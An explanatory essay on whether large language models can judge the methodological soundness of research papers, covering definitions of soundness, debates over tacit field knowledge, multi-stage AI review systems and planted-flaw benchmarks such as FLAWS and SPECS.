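# Can large language models judge the methods of research papers without expertise in the field?

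## What judging a study's methods requires

In peer review, journals and conferences ask other researchers, usually specialists in the same subject, to report on a submitted paper before deciding whether to publish it. Large language models can now produce such reports. Authors run them on their own drafts, reviewers consult them (sometimes against the rules), and a few venues have made them an official part of the process. Researchers disagree about how good these reports are, and the disagreement matters most for experimental design, because that is the part of a review for which editors most want someone who knows the field.

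Methodological soundness is whether a study's design, measurements and analysis can support its conclusions. Reviewers also assess novelty, importance and clarity, but a paper can do well on all three and still be unsound. A startling result from contaminated samples may be new, important and clearly reported, but it isn't credible. A careful repetition of an old experiment is sound but not new. Soundness also differs from truth, since a well-run trial can reach the wrong answer by chance.

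At least one journal is testing separate reviews of soundness. In July 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) started an experiment in which every submission gets one AI-generated review that covers only soundness, in addition to the usual human reviews.

### A paper as a hierarchy

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, give soundness a formal definition. They wrote it for papers in AI and language processing, but it fits most empirical work. A paper has four levels: the method (the experimental setup), the results it produced, the conclusions the authors draw from those results, and the findings, which sum up the conclusions as a contribution to knowledge. Write F for the set of findings, C(f) for the conclusions under a finding f, and R(c) for the results under a conclusion c. Then:

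- A result is sound if the method follows best scientific practice and could plausibly have produced that result.
- A conclusion c is sound if every result in R(c) is sound and together they support c.
- A finding f is sound if every conclusion in C(f) is sound and together they support f.
- The paper is sound only if every finding in F is sound.

A break at any level therefore affects everything above it. Dycke and Gurevych assume that C(f) and R(c) contain nothing superfluous, so the loss of a single result leaves the conclusion that rests on it unsupported. In real papers, the evidence is often redundant. Authors may report the same effect in three datasets, and a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the other two. The definition also treats a paper as either sound or unsound, whereas a working reviewer has to tell an editor how bad the problem is.

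Dycke and Gurevych also distinguish soundness from convincingness. Authors persuade partly through their credibility and appeals to emotion, neither of which supports a finding.

Under their definition, a reviewer needs knowledge from outside the paper to judge whether a method follows best practice. To judge whether the conclusions follow from the results, and the findings from the conclusions, the reviewer needs mostly the paper itself. Suppose researchers compare their system with three rivals and claim that it beats every existing system. Anyone who reads the results table carefully can see that the claim is too broad. Dycke and Gurevych built an experiment on these links between results, conclusions and findings for that reason, and the automatic reviewers in it showed no significant reaction when the links were broken.

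### Four abilities

"Background knowledge" covers two rather different things, and a reviewer needs more than knowledge, so it helps to split the task into four abilities.

One requirement is reading the paper correctly, including the tables, figures and appendix. This often goes wrong. The economist Joshua Gans guesses that about half the reviews he has received were substantially or wholly AI-written. In *what to do about ai referee reports*, he lists several signs of this, including complaints about missing proofs that were in the appendix.

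Judging a study's methods also requires general methods knowledge, which applies across fields. It covers controls, sample size, confounding (another difference between two groups that could explain the effect) and data leakage (information from the test data reaching a model during training). A good statistician who moves from psychology to crop science can still use most of it.

Field knowledge is what specialists know about their instruments, data, standard practice and past failures, and "domain expertise" means having that knowledge. Some of it is in textbooks, and some is shared mainly in conversation between people who have had the same experiment fail.

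Finally, the reviewer has to weigh severity, or how much each flaw weakens the paper's claims. Nearly every study has flaws, so a review that lists twenty of them in no particular order gives the editor little help.

### An invented study with two flaws

A team trains an image classifier to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The team has 10,000 images from 3,000 patients at one hospital, and it assigns 8,000 of the images at random to training and the other 2,000 to testing. The classifier picks out 95% of the collapsed lungs in the test images, with few false alarms. The team concludes that the classifier recognises collapsed lungs and that emergency departments could use it to flag patients who need urgent treatment.

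The random split is a mistake. With 10,000 images from 3,000 patients, many patients must have several images each, so splitting by image puts pictures of the same person in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then score well partly by recognising ribcages from the training images. This is data leakage. A reviewer can catch it by reading the paper with general knowledge of methods and no knowledge of lungs, provided she connects the number of images with the number of patients, which may be stated pages apart.

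The other flaw appears nowhere in the text. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, then take more X-rays to check progress. Many images labeled "collapsed lung" therefore show a tube, and a classifier can score well by detecting tubes, even though the emergency patients who matter most don't have one yet. A radiologist would probably think of this quickly. A statistician might ask whether the classifier relies on some shortcut, as she could ask of any image study, but she would not know which shortcut to look for, or that the obvious check is to score the classifier separately on images without a tube.

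Judging how serious these flaws are also requires knowledge of the field. The leak is embarrassing but fairly easy to fix by splitting the data by patient, training again, and reporting whatever lower number results. The tubes may invalidate the finding altogether. A reviewer who doesn't know radiology would put the leak at the top of her report because it is the only serious problem she can see. The ranking also depends on the claim, since the tubes would hardly matter if the model were proposed only as a tool for sorting a hospital's archive of old X-rays.

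The tubes also make it harder to separate the method from the upper links. The step from "95% in the test images" to "recognises collapsed lungs" looks fine unless the reader knows what else could have produced the 95%, and that knowledge comes from the field. Dycke and Gurevych are therefore right to hedge their claim that the upper links depend on the paper alone.

### Whose expertise?

Judging methods "without expertise in the field" could mean that the language model lacks the expertise or that its user does.

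A model's review of the X-ray study might mention the tubes. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, including radiology papers, so "without expertise" may be the wrong description of them. Researchers can test this by giving models papers with known flaws and counting how many of those flaws the reviews mention.

Whether a model's review is useful also depends on the user's own expertise. Suppose the review does mention the tubes, but as one of ten objections, six of which are mistaken. A radiologist can strike out the six in a few minutes. A journalist, a grant officer or a reviewer from a neighbouring field can't do that, and if the review leaves the tubes out, nothing in it will show them that something is missing. So a model could have a good deal of expertise and still be unsafe for a layperson to rely on. A specialist can fill in what a model misses, so even one with large gaps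 can be useful to her.

### How a model review comes about

A review's content depends on the procedure as well as the model. In the simplest procedure, a single-prompt review, someone gives the model the paper and one instruction. Its main weakness, according to Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, is that a model can work through only a limited amount of text at once, including its own reasoning, and checking a long technical paper properly can take more than that.

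Running the same prompt many times and pooling the answers raises recall, the share of the real flaws that the reviews catch. It also lowers precision, the share of the criticisms that are any good. Jayaram and colleagues illustrate this with a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance each time of hitting a critical error. Ten runs leave a person with about 100 issues to sift for one that counts. (At those odds, if the runs are independent, all ten miss the error about a third of the time.)

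A review system runs a model in several stages or gives it tools. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) first divides the paper into thematic segments and allots more computation to the dense ones. Separate components then check one segment each, with the whole paper available as context. A final component merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses web search to catch fabrications such as nonexistent theorems. The system in *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) reads the manuscript in detail before it writes any review. Some systems are agents, in which the model chooses its own next steps and can search the literature or run code to recompute a number. Developers also train models specifically for reviewing, and *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both these methods and agent-based ones.

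Segmenting a paper should mostly help a model read it, while search could supply field knowledge that the manuscript lacks. For example, a query about X-ray collections might turn up an old complaint about chest tubes. It is less clear whether either helps the model judge how serious a flaw is.

### Why the question is pressing

Submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers, most visibly in machine learning. Jayaram and colleagues compiled these counts for the field's three flagship conferences:

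| Year | ICLR | ICML | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,955 | 6,538 | 12,345 |
| 2024 | 7,304 | 9,653 | 15,671 |
| 2025 | 11,672 | 12,107 | 21,575 |
| 2026 | 19,809 | 24,371 | 29,703 (estimate) |

The combined total roughly tripled in three years, though the last NeurIPS figure is a projection from earlier growth. Submissions to ICLR 2027 appear to have risen above that trend. In a social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put them at 60,000, more than in all the conference's earlier years together. The figure is unofficial, and Hiemstra gave it while arguing against AI reviewing, which he called "completely insane".

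Other venues report the same pressure. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. The conference also added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and by June 2026 received that many in 19, according to a figure relayed by Jessica (2026) in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. She describes a "review death spiral" in which overloaded reviewers become less reliable, so a sloppy paper is more likely to get through review and more people submit sloppy papers.

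Reviewers can reject some submissions without expertise in the field. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists twenty submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain blanks, "TBD" entries or notes describing the reported numbers as placeholders for real measurements. Shah cautions that the notes don't establish whether AI was involved. A reviewer who reads the tables to the end will catch these problems, so specialists spend their time on the papers that look finished.

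Reviewers already use language models. The best evidence comes from ICML 2026, where the organisers banned some reviewers from using them and allowed others limited help. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed participants afterwards in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Of the respondents under the ban, 22.5% admitted to using a model anyway, and 91.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using one. The true rates could differ considerably, because only about 7% of the conference's reviewers answered and the survey left out those the organisers had caught breaking the ban. An AI-text detector, run on a sample of the reviews, classed 52.2% of those for papers under the ban as human-written, and 37.0% of those for papers under the permissive policy. But detectors often misclassify human reviews that a model has only polished, so these figures are a poor guide to how many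 reviewers relied on a model for their judgments.

Outside computer science, less data is available and the rules on using AI in peer review tend to be stricter. The journal publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the wording of reports they have written themselves but tells them not to share the manuscript with AI tools, according to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026). In computer science, ICLR offered authors private feedback from the AI tool PAT for its 2027 conference, including feedback on methodological rigor, but gave reviewers no access to it (ICLR, 2026).

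Most such rules try to reserve judgement for people. ICML's permissive policy allowed reviewers to use a model to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Of the reviewers under that policy, 36.5% told Kim and colleagues that they had used a model in at least one forbidden way. Not everyone agrees that judgement should be reserved for people. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct.

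## Three positions on what models can and cannot judge

King and Worthington are at the opposite end of a long argument from working scientists who think models lack the field's knowledge because specialists never wrote much of it down. Some computer scientists think models have absorbed the relevant principles but misapply them or give them too little weight. The people who build review systems think most bad AI reviews come from giving one model one instruction, and that a better procedure already finds serious flaws.

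A person can hold more than one of these views, but people with different views tend to have different kinds of papers in mind. Those who talk about missing knowledge are often thinking of laboratory work, while those who build review systems mostly deal with mathematics and computer science, where the paper itself contains more of what a reviewer needs.

### Knowledge that never reaches print

In *AI reviewers are here — we are not ready*, an essay published in *Nature* in December 2025, Giorgio Gilestro argues that language models lack knowledge that researchers have. In a passage that Tournier quotes, he writes that researchers know which experiments are feasible with realistic money and time, and "which protocols are robust or temperamental". A language model "can only reflect the literature". Gilestro adds that published claims can be exaggerated and that the literature lags behind practice.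 Specialists may have dropped a technique while its replacement has barely begun to appear in a model's training text.

The delay is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a model with web search can read last month's papers. But search can't find knowledge that nobody has published.

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied unpublished knowledge for decades, and *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells one of his cases, about the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs on high-voltage pulses. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. A long lead has high inductance (it resists sudden changes in current), so the laser didn't work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside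 down in a frame just above the electrode. Their lasers had a chance of working, even if nobody in the lab could have explained why.

If one of the unlucky groups had published a paper reporting that the design fails, a reviewer with only the paper and the diagrams would have found nothing wrong with the method. Someone from a working laboratory would have asked where the group put the capacitor.

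A reviewer without such knowledge can still fall back on general standards and ask for a larger sample or another control, which the field sometimes has good reason to do without. Gilestro calls this habit "algorithmic perfectionism", and it leads to irrelevant feedback, according to the summary of his essay in Academica's *AI-powered reviewing tools like LLMs must first be reviewed themselves*. Jessica has a related worry about automated checks for things like robustness and preregistration (registering the study plan in advance). She thinks the checks can help human reviewers but objects to using them to separate good papers from bad, because "ensuring good science is not so simple as finding the right checklist".

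Gilestro even defends disagreement among human reviewers, since it comes from differences in their practical experience. For example, one reviewer may have spent a year watching an assay fail that another has never had trouble with. A journal that sent every paper to the same model would lose that variety. Jayaram and colleagues, who are far more optimistic about automation, also list a narrowing of opinion among its risks.

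Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* that models don't belong to a field's community. A peer shares the "same argumentative world" as the author and reads the paper in light of the field's current disputes, fashions and vulnerabilities. This matters for judging methods because those vulnerabilities include measurements that insiders have learned to distrust. Much of Bhardwaj's case, though, concerns responsibility. Models have no stake in whether a finding is true, and it is unclear who answers for a decision that a model has shaped. The objections about responsibility would stand even if every criticism in an AI review were correct, so they don't settle whether models can judge a study's design.

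In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) accepts that models are good at spotting errors but thinks that tests built on planted errors have little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. He complains about long AI reviews that never reach the core scientific issue. On one paper he refereed, he saw an AI produce more than 30 bullet points.

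Li also rejects King and Worthington's evidence. They had ChatGPT compare human reviews with reviews by Anthropic's Opus, and Li objects that AI models think alike. He adds that the former editors King and Worthington consulted had not read the papers as closely as an author or a referee would. But he doesn't explain why AI reviews miss the core issue. Either ignorance of the field or an inability to tell a core issue from a minor one would explain this.

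### Does a judge need to have done the work?

Collins's own research suggests that a model with no laboratory experience may still be able to judge methods, even if the knowledge it lacks comes from practice. He and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its members do. Collins (2004) argued in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a person can learn a community's language without sharing its physical practice.

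Collins later tested himself, after years among physicists who study gravitational waves. According to the blog post *faking versus making*, physicists emailed about half a dozen questions to him and to a real physicist, and both had to answer without looking anything up. A jury of other physicists failed to identify the sociologist.

Peer review routinely relies on this kind of expertise. A referee for a brain-imaging study may never have run a scanner, and a statistician who reviews clinical trials has usually never treated a patient. So judging methods doesn't strictly require having done the work, but it may still require long conversation with people who do it, which is how Collins learned. Collins wrote in 2024 that human intelligence is collective and belongs to societies. In their paper applying this idea to language models, he and Thorne argue that new scientific knowledge forms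 mostly in talk within small closed groups of experts, and that models have access only to what those groups later write down.

The main example in Collins and Thorne is a paper by a university physicist that attacked the standard design for gravitational-wave detectors, in which the light travels through a vacuum. Collins sent it to a few specialists. One of them called it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for this decision, almost all of them tacit. Five of the eight concern the record of the author or the journal, such as the specialists never having heard of either. Those are reasons not to read a paper, and a referee who doesn't know the author's name couldn't use most of them. The episode is good evidence about how experts choose what to read, but weaker evidence about how they judge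 a design once they agree to read about it.

Collins and Thorne concede that although Collins could pass for a physicist in writing, his ability to make the physicists' judgements was incomplete because he never served a general apprenticeship in physics. This weakens the case for treating a model's fluent answers as proof that it can referee. It also suggests that access to the experts' conversation wouldn't be enough, since Collins had 45 years of it.

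Collins and Thorne themselves concede most of the points needed to answer their argument. They accept that unwritten knowledge tends to get written down, and physicists now describe the trouble with the laser in terms of inductance. New unwritten knowledge keeps appearing, so the gap between what experts know and what is written down never closes. But on this account the gap is widest at the research front, and many submitted papers use settled methods. Collins and Thorne also describe "hypernormal" sciences, whose members agree so completely on procedure that machines could contribute to the research itself. Their example is molecular biology, which fits poorly with Gilestro's account of unreliable protocols and Li's doubts about the life sciences. They also accept that models could learn from speech, though they think this would be dangerous without the boundaries that expert groups maintain.

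Collins and Thorne have weaker evidence for their claim that models fail on any question that has not been discussed in writing. They rely on a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. Their version is set after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models on their panel, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised switching, while all ten people whose answers they kept wondered whether the contestant might now prefer the goat.

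It's a nice result, but it rests on one puzzle, ten people and old models. Collins and Thorne also predict that later models will get the puzzle right because people will have discussed it by then, so only success on a new puzzle could count against them.

Their observation that people assess their own expertise before making a claim, and that models don't, matters more for reviewing. *More problems of large language models* (2026) includes failures of this kind in a list of 13 types of model error. A human referee can tell the editor that she isn't competent to judge the statistics, and the editor can then find someone who is.

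### Having the principle and misjudging the case

Dycke and Gurevych reach a different diagnosis by elimination. A poor review can have many causes, because reviewing combines several tasks, including recalling the literature, understanding the text and reasoning in steps. They isolated the task of checking whether a paper's results support its conclusions and findings, which they think depends mainly on the paper itself. When automatic reviewers fail at this task, a lack of field knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

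Their evidence concerns what review generators write by default, and they say they did not probe the underlying language models. A model might fail to mention a broken inference in its review but still explain the problem well when asked.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) found that models often name a flaw and then excuse it. They showed models pairs of machine-learning experiment designs, one from a published paper and one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. Even Anthropic's Opus 5 answered wrongly in at least one of the two presentation orders on 22% of pairs. One flawed design left certain failures out of a win rate. A model called this exclusion a red flag when the original design came first, but said the exclusion dealt with the failures "perfectly" when the flawed design came first.

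Ebadian and colleagues describe several habits that lead to such errors. A model may treat common practice as proof of validity, or open disclosure of a dubious step as a sign of rigour. It may repeat the justification given for a design as if it were evidence. It may also find fault with both designs but fail to identify which fault is decisive.

Deference to common practice is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lack knowledge of the field, because a model must have learned a field's usual methods to defer to them too much. It fits Gilestro's remark fairly well, since a system that reflects the literature will also reflect its bad practices.

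The Stanford computer scientist James Zou holds a milder version of this position. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), he finds that AI excels at spotting gaps but that people are still needed for judgement calls.

How to improve AI reviews depends on whether models already have the relevant knowledge. If they do, a developer might draw it out with better instructions, perhaps by making the model rank its objections and defend the ranking. Otherwise, a specialist has to supply it.

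One objection is that a reviewer may weigh problems badly because she doesn't know the field. In the invented X-ray study, she could mention the chest tubes and still rank them as less serious than the overlapping patients because she doesn't know how common the tubes are. The contradictory verdicts that Ebadian and colleagues found are harder to explain this way, since the model's knowledge of the field is the same whichever design comes first.

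### A better procedure

The builders of review systems agree that an ordinary AI review is poor. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who ran the AAAI-26 pilot, write in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that simply asking off-the-shelf models to review papers doesn't produce high-quality reviews. They divided the job into five stages, covering the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code to test calculations in the evaluations and correctness stages, and could search the web in the significance stage. The system then drafted a review, checked it for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revised it. Each review cost less than a dollar, and survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria.

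Such designs are based on the idea that much of what looks like ignorance or bad judgement is a lack of attention. Jayaram and colleagues observe that a single call to a model is more likely to accept complex mathematical claims without scrutiny. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis, a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false claim. PAT, running on the same model, constructed a counterexample, so the difference came from the procedure and not the training. The case also counts against the idea that models can only repeat what people have written, although mathematics is about the most favourable field for such a result, since a proof contains most of the evidence needed to check it.

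Human reviewers are inconsistent, too. Jayaram and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two committees independently judged the same tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of the decisions, compared with about 35% if they had accepted papers at random. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that people should judge AI tools against the documented performance of human review, which is well short of the ideal. They add that many early studies tested simple set-ups of models that are now obsolete.

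Jayaram and colleagues claim less for their system, PAT, than King and Worthington claim for AI reviews. Like the AAAI system, PAT gives no scores, and they limit it to objective errors and suggested improvements. They think it is ready to help authors and human reviewers, though they acknowledge that it sometimes marks a correct proof as wrong. They expect such systems to write independent supporting reviews later, and they think full automation is plausible at some point after that.

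Biswas and colleagues list difficulty in prioritising issues among their system's weaknesses, so they concede much of what Ebadian and colleagues say about severity. They have a weaker answer to Gilestro, who complains about what published work leaves out, because their system had instructions to cite only published work from relevant venues.

### Automated research needs a judge

Some researchers see reviewing papers as one instance of a larger problem. AI systems now propose and run experiments, and someone or something has to decide which are worth running and what the results establish. Ebadian and colleagues point out that an AI agent may implement a method, run the training jobs and report the results without recognising that the experiment can't support its claim. People can't check every such design by hand. Ebadian and colleagues therefore treat judging experimental methods as a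 problem of "scalable oversight", the term AI safety researchers use for supervising AI work that has grown beyond what people can check directly.

They are particularly concerned about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers can often measure progress in making models more capable on a fixed benchmark, but a team studying how models might mislead their users has to decide how to reproduce the behaviour and what would count as evidence of it. The team can't use a score to check whether it made those decisions well. If automation speeds up capabilities research but researchers can't trust it with these decisions, safety research falls behind.

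Several standard techniques already depend on a judge. A developer can have a model write many proposals and keep only the best, filter out weak proposals, or have the model criticise its own work. Selection can make the effect of a judge's bias worse. If the judge mistakes detail for rigour, having more proposals to choose from makes it more likely that the winner is detailed but not rigorous.

Mistakes also have different consequences here than in peer review. Journals usually require authors to answer every objection, which is why Li minds the long lists so much. An automated system that wrongly rejects a sound design loses some computing time. A flaw that it misses may do more harm, because later experiments can build on the result without a specialist checking the work. So people who come to the subject from oversight care most about missed flaws and about how well a model judges without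 an expert to correct it.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, which call for different kinds of evidence.

- Do model reviews catch serious flaws? The builders of review systems say that theirs do, and Dycke and Gurevych say that the ones they tested don't. Researchers can test this with flaws planted in sound papers or with mistakes that authors really made. Planted flaws are easier to score, but they may not resemble the ones that referees meet.

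- When a model misses a flaw, what went wrong? Gilestro would expect missing knowledge, and Ebadian and colleagues expect poor weighing. One way to find out is to tell the model that a flaw exists, or what type it is, and ask again. A model that can then identify the flaw probably had the knowledge already, although a generous hint can supply some of it.

- Does soundness depend on the field? If a good design looks much the same in ecology as in machine learning, then general methods knowledge goes a long way, and perhaps a fixed checklist does too. If it doesn't, the successes in computer science and mathematics, where the best-known review systems operate, are weak evidence about a biology laboratory.

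- Can someone outside the field use the result? The builders of PAT and the AAAI system gave their reviews to authors, referees and conference organisers, nearly all of whom knew the subject and could throw out the bad objections. A reader from outside the field would have to take the same list on trust.

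## Do models find flaws planted in full papers?

Planting flaws in sound papers is the easiest way to measure recall, because researchers then know what a good review should mention. Models have become fairly good at finding these flaws, and in 2026 the best found about 60 to 80% of them, depending on the test and the instructions. That is weaker evidence that models can judge methods than it looks, because a planted flaw often leaves traces in the text that a real one doesn't.

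### How a planted-flaw test works

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, began with 623 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2025. All of them first appeared online after January 2025, which made it less likely that the models under test had seen the originals in training. Two language models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, planted the errors, and each went through the same steps:

1. The model listed the paper's central claims, keeping to those that evidence could prove false.
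2. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermined the claim. The instructions ruled out typos and flat contradictions between neighbouring sentences.
3. Fresh copies of the model removed edits that weren't errors at all, then those that a reviewer would probably spot easily.
4. Another copy received the altered paper, with a warning that someone had broken one of its claims, and searched for the error. Xi and colleagues discarded every error that it found.

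Only 7% of GPT 5's 9,154 errors passed, compared with 39% of Gemini's 4,025. Xi and colleagues then turned the altered papers into PDFs and kept one error per paper, which left 713 paper-error pairs.

One of the altered papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding for each other's submissions. Conference software assigns papers using a score based partly on how similar they are to a reviewer's own work. In the original study, a bid doubled this score, but Gemini changed the formula so that a bid added 0.1. For a paper of average similarity, a bid now raised the score from 0.26 to 0.36 instead of 0.52. The altered paper still reported that colluders were assigned up to 30% of the papers they wanted, a result that such a small increase could hardly produce.

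The model under test sees only the PDF. It has to return up to ten passages containing the most serious errors, with the worst first. It scores a hit "at k" if at least one of its first k passages matches a passage that the planted error affects. Xi and colleagues accept a match if a model judge recognises the two passages as the same, or if their similarity exceeds 0.5, where

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) ÷ (words in the longer passage).

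On the collusion paper, Gemini returned four passages, all wrong. Grok 4 ranked the altered formula sixth, which counted as a miss at k = 3 but a hit at k = 10.

GPT 5 did best overall. Its top passage hit the planted error in 9.0% of papers, its top three in 19.2% and its full list in 39.1%. When up to ten passages per paper were counted, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 reached 35.2%, while Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 19.8% and 23.4%. Part of this spread comes from how many passages each model returned, typically nine for GPT 5 and DeepSeek and only four for Gemini. A person who checked everything GPT 5 flagged would read about 22 passages for each planted error found, although some of the other passages may point to real problems in the original papers.

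These scores are hard to interpret as a general detection rate. The fourth step removed the errors that a model had already found, so the remaining ones are unusually difficult for models. But the scoring is generous, because it checks only whether the model quoted the right passage. A model that quoted the collusion formula for a bad reason would get full credit.

GPT 5 also found 30.9% of the errors that it had planted itself, although a copy of GPT 5 had just missed all of them, even with a warning. Looser scoring in the final test explains part of the difference. The rest is probably chance, since a model can miss a flaw on one run and catch it on the next.

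### Five stages against one prompt

FLAWS asked models to look for errors, but a referee has to write a whole review. Biswas and colleagues tested whether an ordinary review would mention a planted flaw. They built a benchmark called SPECS, for which GPT-5.4 planted 783 flaws in 120 papers from the AAAI-25 conference, and ran their AAAI-26 review system on it.

SPECS has one type of flaw for each of the system's five stages, all of which ran on GPT-5. The story stage checks how the authors define the problem and whether their evidence supports the main argument. The presentation stage checks clarity and organisation. The evaluations stage checks baselines (the rival methods used for comparison), datasets, metrics and statistics, and the correctness stage checks equations, proofs, algorithms and tables. The significance stage compares the work with earlier publications. Each stage receives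 the findings of the previous ones. The system also reads every paper in two formats, because in early trials the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.

A model judge counted a flaw as caught only if the review identified that specific error and the judge could quote the passage that identified it. The "Matching stage" column below gives the result for the stage meant to catch each type of flaw.

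| Type of flaw | Number planted | Single prompt | Matching stage | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

Of the flaw types, evaluations and correctness are the closest to methodological soundness. The full system caught 76% of these flaws. The single prompt, a plain request for a review, caught 56%, even though critics expect models to be weakest in this part of the job. The full system's higher score supports its builders' case for dividing the work into stages, but the system also made at least eight calls to the model where the single prompt made one. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of dividing up the work from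 the benefit of using more computation.

The significance row is the only one in which the final review did worse than the matching stage. The system found some of these flaws but left them out of the final review, which looks more like it misjudged their importance than that it lacked knowledge.

Two people independently inspected 35 of the planted flaws. They agreed that 22 were errors a peer review ought to raise and that nine were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other four. The 22 included six of the seven correctness flaws and five of the eight evaluation flaws, but only three of the seven presentation flaws and three of the seven significance flaws. This makes the whole table harder to interpret, because a review loses marks for ignoring a trivial planted flaw even though an editor would want it to.

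### Newer models, and fields outside AI

Xi and colleagues tested only models from 2025. The best evidence on later models comes from different tests, so any improvement in scores since FLAWS reflects both better models and flaws that are easier to find.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models could find errors planted in papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. Two more tests followed in November 2026. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues put 357 into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest single model in all three tests. Its ranges in the table reflect different prompts or reasoning settings.

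| Papers | GPT-5.5 alone | Best dedicated review system |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fields (24 papers) | 59.8% | 71.6% (OpenAIReview) |
| Psychology (10) | 66–71% | 57% (Refine.ink) |
| Astrophysics (15) | 60.5–68.9% | 70.6% (Skepthical) |
| Machine learning (15) | 63.9–81.1% | 76.7% (Skepthical) |

OpenAIReview, a University of Chicago project unconnected with the company OpenAI, checks a paper one passage at a time against a running summary of what came before. Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom work at Chicago, found that this procedure raised recall by 24.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, but by only 11.8 for GPT-5.5. On the psychology papers, GPT-5.5 at 30 cents a paper outperformed Refine.ink, a commercial service that cost about $50.

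Zubeldia and colleagues, who built the review system Skepthical, found that a good prompt alone can provide much of the benefit of such a system. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% of the astrophysics errors and 43.9% of the machine learning errors. Long instructions on what to check raised these rates to 53.3% and 72.2%, still in a single call. A review system therefore has to beat a well-instructed model. Skepthical was ahead of GPT-5.5 with a concise version of those instructions by less than two percentage points in both fields.

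The choice of model mattered more than anything else. Given the same one-sentence request, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 12% of the astrophysics errors and GPT-5.5 about 60%, so people testing different models in the same month could reasonably disagree about whether AI can review papers. Small specialised models did worst. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the detector released with PaperAudit-Bench, another 2026 benchmark for errors in research papers. The detector, based on the small open model Qwen3-14B, caught 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. It might do better on the kinds of error it was designed to find.

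GPT-5.5 caught planted flaws in experimental design more often than small changes to formulas. Nguyen and colleagues used three design flaws, which were reversed causality, misread results and p-hacking (trying analyses until one comes out significant). GPT-5.5 caught 67.0% of these alone and 85.2% when it ran inside OpenAIReview, but under 50% of the formula changes either way. This is evidence against the view that models can check sums but not designs. However, all three design flaws are textbook cases that a reviewer with general methods knowledge could recognise in any field.

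Missing information was harder for models to detect. They caught practically all of Litvak's first batch of errors, so he made the test harder, largely by deleting text. Together, the systems he tried found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. From one paper he had removed the disclosures about preregistration and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged either omission. Litvak thinks a careful referee would, because the omissions leave open the possibility of p-hacking.

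A large part of judging methods is noticing what is missing, because a missing control leaves no incorrect sentence to find. Deleting a disclosure makes the report worse but doesn't change the study, so removing a control that the conclusions depend on would be a better test. SPECS and some other tests include missing comparisons, but Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out missing controls and the adequacy of experiments, which they considered too hard to score.

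### How people do on similar tasks

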